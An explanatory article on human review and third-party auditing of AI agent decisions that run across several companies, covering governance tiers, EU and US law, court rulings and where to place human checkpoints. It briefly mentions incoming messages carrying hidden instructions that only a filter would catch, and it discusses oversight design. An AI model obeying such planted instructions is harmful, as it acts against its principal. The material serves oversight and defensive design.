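# Human review and independent auditing of AI decisions made across several companies

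## What is an AI decision chain between companies?

An AI decision chain between companies is a series of automated steps, run by two or more organisations, that together produce one decision. For example, a retailer's system requests a price, a supplier's system makes an offer, a third firm's system checks the supplier against a list of barred companies, and an order goes out. Some of these steps now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can interpret free text, negotiate terms and choose the next action without a script. People at the firms may not see the decision until after the order has gone out, if at all. Companies that use such chains have to decide where people should check the decisions. They also need a way for an outsider to verify that the systems follow the companies' agreements with each other.

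### Agents, principals and delegated authority

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from simpler automation that uses a language model. If one supplier has no stock, an agent can search elsewhere, change the query or propose a substitute, while a fixed workflow would return an error. The harness is the software around the model that turns its text into actions, such as a database query, an email or a purchase order, and feeds the results back. Approval checkpoints are usually part of the harness. For example, when the model proposes a purchase, the harness holds it until somebody approves it.

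The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In a purchase, the buying company is the principal of the purchasing agent, and the supplier or its agent is the counterparty. Delegated authority is what a principal has permitted its agent to do or agree to, with limits such as a maximum price. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents up to August 2026, describes a range from making recommendations, through reversible actions under approval, to actions that directly change something outside the system. A company can move an agent along this range by giving it broader credentials, without improving the model.

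Zhu and Cai also distinguish how long authority lasts from how long memory lasts. An agent may still have permission to spend money long after the exchange that granted it, and the policy behind that permission may have changed by then. They separate the people a decision affects from the principal who delegated it. A customer waiting for the goods, or a subcontractor whose work depends on them, did not authorise anything and may be unable to see the chain.

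The ways people can oversee an agent differ mostly in timing. With a human in the loop, the agent acts only after a person approves the action, as when a purchasing manager signs off each order. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene, as when the manager follows negotiations on a screen and can halt them. In review afterwards, a person examines decisions that have already taken effect, as when the manager reads a sample of last week's orders.

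Waiting for approval delays every order, including the many that need no correction. Watching avoids that delay, but it protects the company only if the watcher has time to act between the agent's decision and its effect. Reid and colleagues warn that when both sides of a transaction run automatically, this interval may end before a person can intervene, unless the designers have built in a pause. Zhu and Cai likewise do not treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Review afterwards can correct a decision only as far as somebody can still undo it, which is often not very far between companies.

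### Three tiers of governance

How much control a company has over a chain depends on whose agents take part in it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their permissions, keeps all the records and can shut the whole system down. A company whose agents sort requests for technical help and pass them between departments fits this category. It fits even if it rents the underlying model from an AI vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

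In *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents under agreed rules. The contractual rules cover matters such as obligations, liability and disputes, and the technical rules cover shared message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them as terms of participation. The participants' interests may coincide, as in a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks shared fraud patterns without sharing customer data. Their interests may also diverge, as when a buyer and a supplier both want a deal but disagree about the price.

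In *open environments*, agents meet with no central authority and no shared agreement. A company may not know which principal a counterparty represents, or even whether the counterparty is an AI system. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. A company that still wants to operate there can limit what its agent can do, or rely on voluntary identity registries and reputation systems, though these are largely immature.

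A company's deployment choices determine its tier, but the company may misjudge which tier it is in. Reid and colleagues describe a service built for human customers or suppliers. Once a customer sends an AI agent to use the service, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern, and the failures of the other tiers become possible even though the company has changed nothing.

Contracts between firms, and the possibility of auditing against them, belong mainly to federated governance. Reid and colleagues compare this tier with aviation to show that shared rules can work. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because both countries follow a common international framework. The comparison illustrates a mature arrangement more than the present state of AI agents. According to the same report, vendors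 may adopt incompatible standards, and no institution is clearly responsible for joining their identity systems together.

### Why shared rules do not give shared control

Two features make federated governance harder than running agents inside one company. Reid and colleagues call them cross-organisational opacity and cross-boundary irreversibility.

Opacity means that neither firm can see inside the other's system. The buyer cannot inspect the design of the supplier's agent, its configuration or its state during a negotiation, and the supplier cannot inspect the buyer's agent either. Each firm's logs, identity records and monitoring cover only its own systems and are not linked to the other firm's by default. Some of this opacity is deliberate and legitimate, since a buyer who could read the sales agent's instructions might find the supplier's lowest acceptable price. Reid and colleagues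 therefore propose shared instruments, such as joined records and joint tests, that show what passes between the firms, rather than full inspection of counterparties.

Errors can pass through an opaque boundary undetected. Two systems may exchange a correctly formatted message but interpret a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" differently. Each agent then acts consistently on its own interpretation, and the error becomes apparent only when the goods are late or the bill is wrong.

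A similar problem affects checks that look independent. Firms are likely to buy their models from the same few providers, and a company cannot find out whether its counterparty uses the same provider unless their agreement requires disclosure. Research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A second firm's approval may therefore add less assurance than it appears to.

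Technical standards for communication between agents do not remove the opacity. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google announced in 2025 and which is now a Linux Foundation project, is designed to let one agent find another and pass it a task while the internal workings of both stay hidden. It defines the messages and the stages of a task, including a stage at which the receiving agent needs more input. Zhu and Cai stress that the protocol does not establish whether an agent can do what it advertises, or whether a task with the status "completed" matches what the principal wanted. Verified credentials identify the sender but do not show that the deal it proposes is a good one.

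Irreversibility means that neither firm can undo a commitment alone. Inside one company, a manager who spots a mistaken order can cancel it. Once a supplier has accepted the order, it may ship goods, reserve stock or hire subcontractors, and the buyer then needs the supplier's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court. All of these move at the pace of people or courts, while the agents may have made the commitment in seconds. Similarly, a company that sends a confidential file to a counterparty has no technical means of getting it back.

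How irreversible a decision is depends partly on how the firms design the process. Two firms can agree that no deal becomes final until a day has passed, which gives people on both sides a chance to withdraw. The delay sacrifices some speed, which is one of the reasons for automating the negotiation. Without some such arrangement, the two features make each other worse. A mistake is hard to see before the commitment because the relevant facts sit in separate systems, and hard to correct afterwards because another firm has already relied on it.

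### What companies already use

Chains with language-model agents on both sides were still mostly a prospect in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and suppliers of agents, and found two dominant patterns. Companies use agents internally for work whose output a person or a test can check, such as programming and research. For external work, they use narrowly limited agents that extract information from documents or answer customers' questions by a set procedure. Companies rarely connected agents to each other deliberately, even internally. The consultations covered a selection of firms, so they outline the early market but don't measure how common each practice is.

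When AI agents negotiate with another company, they usually deal with a human. The clearest example in the report is Walmart, where agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers within set parameters. Reid and colleagues describe the buying side as live at scale and the supplier side as human. In freight, agents from HappyRobot negotiate rates and arrange bookings for operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, mostly with people at the carriers. Reid and colleagues regard automating both sides as a near-term extension of systems that already work. This forecast is plausible, but automating the supplier side would remove an informal check. A human supplier who receives a strange offer can phone the buyer to ask whether it is intended, and the contract doesn't need to provide for the call.

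Payment systems have moved faster. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some cardholders of two large banks authorise an AI agent to complete purchases. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the transaction. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Buyers and sellers of online advertising also deal through fully automated systems, with exchanges settling auctions in milliseconds. However, Reid and colleagues note that the large platforms' bidding tools do not yet use language-model agents.

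None of this shows that the systems work well. Zhu and Cai treat a product's availability as evidence that it has been deployed, but not that it is reliable. They also point out that repeated use quickly exposes an unreliable agent. If an agent completes a task correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *k* tasks in a row correctly with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 95 per cent, the probability of ten consecutive successes is about 60 per cent. The same calculation applies to a chain in which every step must be right, so three steps at 95 per cent each would all succeed about 86 per cent of the time. Shared models would break the assumption of independence, so this figure illustrates the problem but does not predict how any real chain would perform.

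### A purchase that runs through three firms

A hypothetical purchase, adapted from an example by Reid and colleagues, shows how these difficulties combine. A company needs server hardware and authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. The agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. The original example has two companies, and this version adds a third, an outside service that checks whether the supplier and the goods comply with trade rules and returns a pass or a fail.

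At the start, the purchasing agent reads its spending limit from the buyer's access-management system, the database that records who may do what. Maintenance work interrupts the negotiation, which lasts several days. During that time, a manager at the buying company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the database, but the agent does not check the database again. The two agents agree on a price, say $16,000, the compliance service returns a pass, and the purchasing agent commits the buyer to the deal. The supplier reserves the stock.

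Little looks wrong from inside any one company. The buyer's database held the correct limit at the time of purchase. The sales agent received an acceptance from a properly identified customer. The compliance service answered the question it received, which was about the supplier and the goods, not the buyer's budget. The fault occurred between the check of the buying agent's authority and the use of that authority, and only the buyer has the records that would reveal it. The supplier could not see the limit before or after the correction. The buyer can no longer simply cancel. In the original illustration, its practical recourse is the dispute process of the marketplace where the agents met.

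Reid and colleagues attribute the failure to how the buyer implemented its access system, and they suggest that the agent should have sought confirmation before the final commitment. A person would then have reviewed this order, but that review would not have shown whether the company's other agents also work from outdated limits.

In a review, unlike an audit, a person decides one case. For example, a manager looks at the $16,000 order and approves, changes or refuses it. The manager needs the facts of the order, enough time and the power to stop it. Whether a manager should review an order of this size depends on what is at stake, and the law lists some kinds of decision that require review.

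In a third-party audit, a body independent of the parties examines the system against stated criteria, which between companies come largely from the contract. The auditor's formal conclusion, stated with a given level of confidence for others to rely on, is called assurance. Suppose the contract requires each agent to confirm its authority immediately before it commits its principal. An auditor would examine how the purchasing agent obtains its limit, change the limit during a test negotiation, and compare a sample of past orders with the limits in force when the agent placed them. This audit could uncover the outdated check even in a month when every order was below $10,000 and a manager reviewing the orders would have had no reason to refuse any of them.

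## Which decisions in a chain count as high-stakes?

A company can identify the high-stakes decisions in a chain by consulting legal lists, which name kinds of decisions such as lending or hiring, or by looking at the features of each decision, such as how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. The lists are more predictable, and a company that ignores them may break the law. However, legislators wrote most of them to protect individuals from organisations, and many decisions in a chain between companies are about other companies.

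### Legal lists

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under EU product-safety laws and needs an outside assessment before sale. A system is also high-risk if its purpose appears in the Act's *Annex III*, which lists fairly specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under essential services, for example, the list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals.

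A system on the list can still fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. To use this exception, the provider (the firm that puts the system on the market) must show that the system has one of four limited purposes: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before launch and register the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

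The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For products and safety components, they start on 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their authorities. A system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies often replace the model underneath an AI agent, and whether that counts as a significant design change may be disputed.

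The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR does not list the sectors this covers. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

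California's privacy agency has issued rules on "significant decisions", which provide or deny a person financial or lending services, housing, education, healthcare, or opportunities and pay as an employee or independent contractor. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already automate such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

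On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the 2024 Colorado AI Act, weeks before the original would have taken effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Many older guides describe the original. The replacement will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the category of high-risk systems and regulates automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer.

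Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a consequential decision as one that relates to a consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven domains: education, employment, residential property, financial or lending services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. A less favourable price or other term also counts if it is likely to limit the consumer's access substantially. The definition excludes routine scheduling, the sorting of customer-service requests and most other low-stakes business processes. It also excludes fraud prevention and compliance with economic sanctions, two jobs that companies often outsource.

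The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This covers effects on organisations as well as individuals, and on critical infrastructure and high-value government property. Agencies had one year to put minimum safeguards in place.

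Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sorts federal systems into four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are reversible and brief. Effects are likely to be reversible and short-term at Level II, difficult to reverse and ongoing at Level III, and irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. Officials assign the level using a questionnaire that covers rights, health, economic interests and the environment. The directive thus comes closest to classifying decisions by their features, but it does not bind private companies.

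### What the lists leave out

Suppose a purchasing agent commits a small manufacturer to $2 million of components it cannot use. The manufacturer closes and forty employees lose their jobs. Few business decisions are more serious for the people involved, but this one probably isn't on any of the lists of high-stakes decisions.

The order does not involve assessing anyone's credit or selecting anyone for a job, so it falls outside Annex III. The agent is not a safety component either, because the European Union excluded systems used solely for purposes such as automation or efficiency if their failure would not endanger health and safety. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because the decision concerns a company and affects the employees only indirectly. The California and Colorado rules cover only decisions about individuals. The American and Canadian government rules also cover effects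 on organisations, but they do not bind a private manufacturer.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common uses of agents to the EU laws that apply. A finance agent that checks invoices against purchase orders and triggers payments must comply with the GDPR when it handles data about employees or vendors, but it becomes high-risk under the AI Act only if it evaluates a person's creditworthiness. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They consider the agent's internal design a poor guide to its legal position.

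The gap is reasonable to defend on the grounds that companies can negotiate terms, buy insurance and sue each other, while a person refused a loan usually has to accept the lender's procedure. A duty to treat every large order as high-risk would also burden much ordinary trade. But this defence relies on the parties being roughly equal and bearing the losses themselves. It is weaker when a small supplier depends on one large buyer, or when most of the harm falls on workers and customers who never agreed to the contract.

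Whether the lists cover a decision can also depend on the supplier's legal form. A sole trader is a natural person and can rely on the GDPR, while a company with one employee generally cannot, even if the same refusal would end both businesses. For people who sell their own services, California's rules include contracting opportunities, but Colorado's cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship.

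### A test by features

A test based on features would start from the possible harm and identify the decisions that could cause it. The European Commission already uses such a test when it adds uses to Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under Article 7, it must consider, among other things, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how easily someone could correct it, and whether those people can avoid the outcome or obtain redress. A company can apply similar criteria to its own chain, with one addition for unfamiliar cases.

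Severity is the largest plausible loss compared with what the person or firm bearing it can absorb. A $16,000 order is minor for a national retailer but could use up a small supplier's cash if the buyer cancelled after delivery. The average loss is a poor measure of severity because an agent that saves a little on most orders may still place one that ruins the company.

A decision is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier position before the harm occurs. When two companies are involved, this usually requires the other company's agreement, so a step that is easy to reverse in one firm's database may still be effectively final.

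The number of people affected by a decision includes people outside the contracting firms. A hospital's order for medical supplies may involve two companies and a modest sum, but a late delivery affects every patient who needs the supplies that week.

Novelty differs from the other features because it weakens the grounds for trusting the system without being harmful in itself. If an agent has placed 5,000 orders for office equipment, its record is weak evidence of how well it will handle its first order for industrial chemicals. A new supplier, type of contract or version of the model can also make past results less informative.

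The last feature is whether the person harmed can object. They would need to know that a decision was made, which firm made it, and how to challenge it in time. A subcontractor who stops receiving work may know none of this. An objection protects the person who makes it and also helps the company find an error that its own checks missed. A decision that nobody can contest therefore needs more checking beforehand than a similar one that would soon produce a complaint.

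It seems sensible to treat a decision as high-stakes when a severe loss would be hard to reverse, even if it affects only one firm and the case is familiar. The other features can make a decision high-stakes when it would otherwise fall just short. Together, these features do not give a precise score. Canada's questionnaire does produce one, with a new level at each quarter of the maximum, but the weight of each answer is still a policy choice.

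Classifying decisions by their features has weaknesses that the legal lists avoid. The company that classifies a decision also pays for the review, so it has a reason to call the decision minor. It may not know how a refusal affects the other side. Two firms in the same chain could also classify the same step differently. The features therefore work best as an addition to the legal lists, with the classification written down before a dispute arises.

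### Small decisions that add up

Both approaches can fail if they consider one decision at a time. Suppose a company requires approval for orders above $10,000, and its agent places 300 orders of $4,000 in a month. The agent has spent $1.2 million without needing approval. If the orders contain unrelated mistakes, some overpayments and underpayments may cancel out, but if they all rely on the same outdated price list, the losses accumulate.

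The total loss can also fall on someone outside the company. Suppose forty buyers use the same compliance service, and it wrongly fails one supplier. Each buyer switches to another source and loses almost nothing, but the supplier loses forty customers. A buyer reviewing its own decision would correctly conclude that it had little at stake. Reid and colleagues emphasise a similar problem, in which a failure arises from the interaction between organisations and no single organisation's controls can address it. Only the service could see the total, and it may not know what the buyers do with its answers.

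Older areas of law deal with accumulation by adding decisions together. EU procurement law prohibits public buyers from splitting a purchase to keep it below the value at which the rules apply, unless they have objective reasons. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and must combine smaller ones if they know the same person made them on the same business day. Companies could do the same for AI agents by setting limits on the total per agent, per counterparty and per month. Such limits would catch the 300 orders, but they would catch the forty refusals only if the service also counted how often it failed the same supplier.

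### Which step is the decision?

Before a company can classify a decision, it has to know which step in the chain is the decision. The final step, where somebody refuses the loan or places the order, may do little more than carry out what an earlier system has already determined.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with this problem in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their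 weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She challenged the rejection before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Wiesbaden court was concerned about a gap in protection if the lender alone made the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the decision. The lender would have to, but could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

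The Court of Justice applied the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation met the second condition because it was automated profiling. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. They concluded that the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, they reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the refusal. They left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provided a valid exception.

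After *SCHUFA*, a firm's legal position can depend on how its customers use its output. The same credit score would be a decision if lenders followed it almost automatically, but might be mere information if they gave it little weight. A firm early in the chain may be unable to observe how much its customers rely on its scores. The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It concerned credit scores, so applying it to other services is an inference, though this seems fairly safe for a service that screens individuals and whose customers routinely reject everyone who fails the screening.

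A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of 27 February 2025, addressed what the person can then learn. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given the customer enough information about the logic involved. But the Vienna city authority declined to enforce that finding, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice.

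The judges held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step is enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's interest against the agency's. In a chain, the firm that calculated the result may therefore need to explain a refusal that another firm delivered.

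The same question arises under the AI Act's exception for preparatory tasks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, but they indicate how regulators may apply that exception. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not merely preparatory. The Commission's *Employment* page likewise lists automated tools that match and rank job candidates as high-risk, even though an employer may make the final choice. In healthcare, the Commission includes a public authority's system that evaluates whether someone is eligible for a screening, but generally not one that only identifies people who may need care.

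According to another law firm, Gowling WLG, the draft guidelines also require interconnected and multi-agent systems to be assessed from end to end. A provider could not then avoid the high-risk category by dividing one evaluation among several agents that each perform a small task. The assessment is straightforward when one provider supplies the whole system, but harder when three companies connect agents they bought separately, because no single provider has defined the purpose of the whole chain.

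Other laws require different amounts of automated influence. California's rules apply only if the business uses the output without human involvement. Colorado's law applies only if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The US federal memorandum covers output that is a principal basis for the decision, with or without human oversight. So if a loan officer carefully weighs an automated score against other evidence, the decision would fall under Colorado's law once it takes effect but not under California's rules.

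### Five steps in one purchase

The server hardware purchase in the first section shows how the two approaches differ in practice. In the table, the buyer is assumed to be a medium-sized private company and the supplier another company.

| Step | Legal lists | Test by features |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent reads its spending limit | Not covered | High if many orders depend on the same limit |
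| The two agents negotiate a price | Not covered | Low, because either side can still withdraw |
| The compliance service returns a pass or a fail | Not covered | High, because a wrong answer can exclude a supplier or permit an illegal sale |
| The purchasing agent commits the buyer | Not covered | Moderate at $16,000, high for a sum that the buyer could not afford to lose |
| The supplier reserves the stock | Not covered | Low, unless the stock is scarce |

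The approaches agree about the negotiation and usually about the stock. They disagree most clearly about the spending limit. An outdated limit can affect every order that follows, and nobody outside the buying company can see the error and object to it. But reading the limit from a database looks like a clerical task, so a lawyer would have no reason to examine it.

The compliance check would be harder to classify if the supplier were a sole trader. The service would then process personal data, and the buyer might reject every supplier that failed. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the failing result could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the loss of business affected the trader significantly enough. Colorado's law would still exclude the check to the extent that it concerned economic sanctions.

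The amount matters most at the commitment step. A buyer that could easily absorb a loss of $16,000 might reasonably let the agent proceed. The same buyer should treat the step as high-stakes if the order were for $2 million, or if the agent were about to place its hundredth order of the week with one supplier. None of the lists would distinguish between these cases.

The legal lists can also be stricter than a judgment based on the decision's features. Suppose the buyer were a sole trader who wanted thirty days to pay for a $200 cable, and the supplier's system checked the trader's personal credit first. Judged by its features, the decision would probably be minor, since the sum is small and the trader could pay at once or buy elsewhere. But Annex III has no minimum amount, so the system that assessed the trader's creditworthiness would still be on the list.

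## Where in the chain should a person review a decision?

A person can review a decision at five points in a chain: when a company grants authority to its agent, at the handoff between companies, just before a binding commitment, during a delay before the transaction clears, and on appeal by the person affected. Later reviewers usually know more about the decision but can stop less of it. For a high-stakes purchase, the best point is usually just before the commitment, when the terms are final and either side can still walk away. But a review at that point can't bring back a confidential file that an agent has already sent, and it never happens for a supplier that the chain wrongly rejects, because there is no commitment to review.

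### When the company grants authority

Before the agent starts work, a manager decides what it may buy, how much it may spend and which systems it may use. The manager can still prevent mistakes at this stage. Review here also causes little delay, because it holds up only the company deploying the agent, and only once, however many orders follow.

However, the manager has to judge decisions that agents have not made yet. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, so risk assessors often refuse to approve one until the company has restricted it to a few procedures. They suggest that agents could instead submit their plans for approval. A manager who saw a plan to approach three named suppliers about server hardware would know more than a manager who had approved "purchasing" in general, but would still not know the price or the terms.

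A mistake at this point can affect every later order, as with the outdated spending limit in the server purchase. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents check their authority again before every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff, and that a change of permissions interrupt any task already under way. They also recommend narrowing the authority each time one agent delegates to another, so that an agent asked only to compare prices does not inherit the power to place orders.

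### At the handoff between companies

A reviewer at the handoff can read a message that is about to leave the company or has just arrived, but cannot see how the other company's agent will interpret it or where that agent will send the contents next.

The last point at which anyone can stop a disclosure is just before a message leaves the company. Reid and colleagues propose filters that check outgoing messages for data the company isn't allowed to share. They also propose giving the agent placeholders instead of real values, with a separate program inserting the values the recipient is allowed to have. A person could then review only unusual transfers, such as the first time the company sends design files to a new supplier.

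Reviewing every message would be slow. If a negotiation takes 30 messages and each waits ten minutes for approval, the review delays both companies by five hours. Most of those messages are offers that a later message could replace.

Reviewers can also read the right message and still miss the problem, for example when the two companies define "deadline" differently. An incoming message may contain instructions that a human reader can't see and only a filter would find. For agents inside one company, Reid and colleagues suggest helping reviewers with a standard summary of each handoff that gives the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. Between companies, the summary would have to leave some of this out, since a buyer that explained its full objective might reveal its budget.

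### Just before a binding commitment

Immediately before the commitment, the reviewer can see the final price, quantity and delivery terms, and can still refuse the whole deal. Reid and colleagues call for stop-points at this point in the chain. The company defines which actions have serious consequences, such as a purchase or a bid above a certain value, and builds the system to halt before them. The next section covers how sure an agent must be to proceed without asking.

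A human checkpoint should not depend on the agent choosing to stop. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, treat the checkpoint as a separate component of the application, alongside its agents, tools and data sources. The surrounding software enforces the pause and the application's other limits. Their prototype demonstrates some of these mechanisms, but only within a single application. A buyer can place such a checkpoint in front of its own agent but cannot install one in the supplier's system.

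Reid and colleagues propose that each agent restate the terms in a structured form before either commits, so that the reviewer has something better than a long negotiation transcript. For example, if the purchasing agent records "delivery within 14 days of the order" and the sales agent records "delivery within 14 working days of payment", software can compare the two fields and hold the deal until someone resolves the difference.

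The restatement won't reveal a disagreement if both agents write "delivery within 14 days" but count from different dates, because their records will match. Reid and colleagues therefore also want the companies to agree on what key terms mean. The restatement would also have missed the error in the server purchase, which concerned the buyer's authority rather than the terms. To catch that error, the buyer's software would need to show the reviewer the current limit next to the agreed terms.

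The delay affects both companies. The supplier has to hold its price and perhaps its stock while the buyer's manager reads the order, and the offer may expire before the manager answers. The companies also need to agree which message creates the commitment. If the buyer puts its stop-point before the formal purchase order, but its agent has already written "we accept" in the negotiation, the supplier may argue that a contract already exists.

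Review at this point also misses decisions to reject a supplier. If the compliance service wrongly fails a supplier, the purchasing agent moves on to another one and presents the manager with a sensible order. The manager has no reason to ask about the rejected supplier. A company that wants people to catch wrongful rejections must send them some rejections to review as well as purchases.

### During a delay before the transaction clears

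The one-day delay described in the first section is a clearance period, during which a principal can still withdraw from a deal. Reid and colleagues class clearance periods as a recovery measure for errors that earlier controls missed. For high-value commitments, they also recommend that the contract name an arbitrator and state what evidence will count in a dispute.

The reviewer now has the complete deal and can compare it with others from the same day. This would help with the 300 orders of $4,000 in the previous section, none of which looked serious by itself. The reviewer can still cancel everything, as long as the supplier has not begun work or passed the order to a subcontractor.

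The main weakness of a clearance period is that the purchase goes through if no manager acts, whereas a stop-point would block it. A company that relies on clearance periods therefore needs to assign someone to look at the pending deals, and to check that this person has done so.

The supplier bears much of the cost, because it must reserve goods for a customer who may withdraw. The buyer could also exploit the right to withdraw. Suppose the supplier agrees to sell the servers for $16,000 with a two-day right to withdraw, and a competitor offers them for $15,000 the next morning. The buyer can cancel and save $1,000, leaving the first supplier without a sale after holding the stock. The contract could charge a fee for withdrawal, or allow it only for errors such as an agent exceeding its authority. Limiting withdrawal to errors is fairer to the supplier, but the companies may then argue about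 whether there was an error.

Consumers in the EU already have a comparable right. They can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but not from purchases of custom-made goods. Companies buying from each other generally have to agree on such a right themselves.

Delays can also protect a whole market. Reid and colleagues describe many shopping agents that all switch to whichever seller is cheapest. That seller raises its price when demand surges, and the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. A compulsory delay between each agent's decision and its purchase would slow this cycle and give sellers and regulators time to respond. To protect the market, the delay has to apply to every participant, so a single company cannot achieve much by slowing its own agent.

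### On appeal by the person affected

On appeal, the reviewer can hear from the person affected by the decision, whom earlier reviewers probably never contacted. A rejected loan applicant may be able to show that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The reviewer can then reverse the decision, but the applicant may already have lost the house they wanted to buy. People who appeal wait without the loan, job or contract while the company carries on as usual.

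Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by a decision need their own channels to be notified of it, contest it and obtain a remedy. The law sometimes provides such a channel. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to automate a significant decision, Article 22 of the GDPR entitles the person to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Under California's rules, a business can avoid offering an opt-out from automated decisions if it lets people appeal those decisions to a qualified human reviewer who has the authority to overturn them.

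An appeal can succeed at one company in the chain without correcting the error at its source. For example, if a supplier persuades one buyer that the compliance service confused it with a barred company, the buyer may restore the supplier to its own list while the service keeps sending a fail to its other customers. To prevent this, the contract or the law has to give the buyer's reviewer a way to send the correction back to the service and require the service to act on it.

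### How a request for a person crosses a company boundary

When an agent needs help from a person at another company, its software must pause the task, deliver the question and accept the answer. Three open protocols cover parts of this process.

The Agent2Agent protocol has one task state for missing input and another for missing authorisation. An agent that needs a delivery address would use the input state, while one that lacks a credential or needs permission for a risky action would use the authorisation state. An official specification from 2025 already included the authorisation state, and version 1.0 of the protocol appeared in March 2026.

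The authorisation request moves back towards whoever started the work. An agent that receives the request can also pause its own task, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. The request continues up the chain until it reaches somebody who can decide. Suppose the buyer's agent asked a logistics agent to arrange delivery, and the logistics agent needed permission to use a more expensive carrier. The logistics agent would pause its task and send the request to the buyer's agent, which would pause its own task and pass the request to the buyer's manager.

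This route suits delegation better than negotiation. If the supplier's sales agent needs a manager to approve a discount, the request has to go to someone at the supplier, not back to the buyer. The buyer may see only that the task is taking longer.

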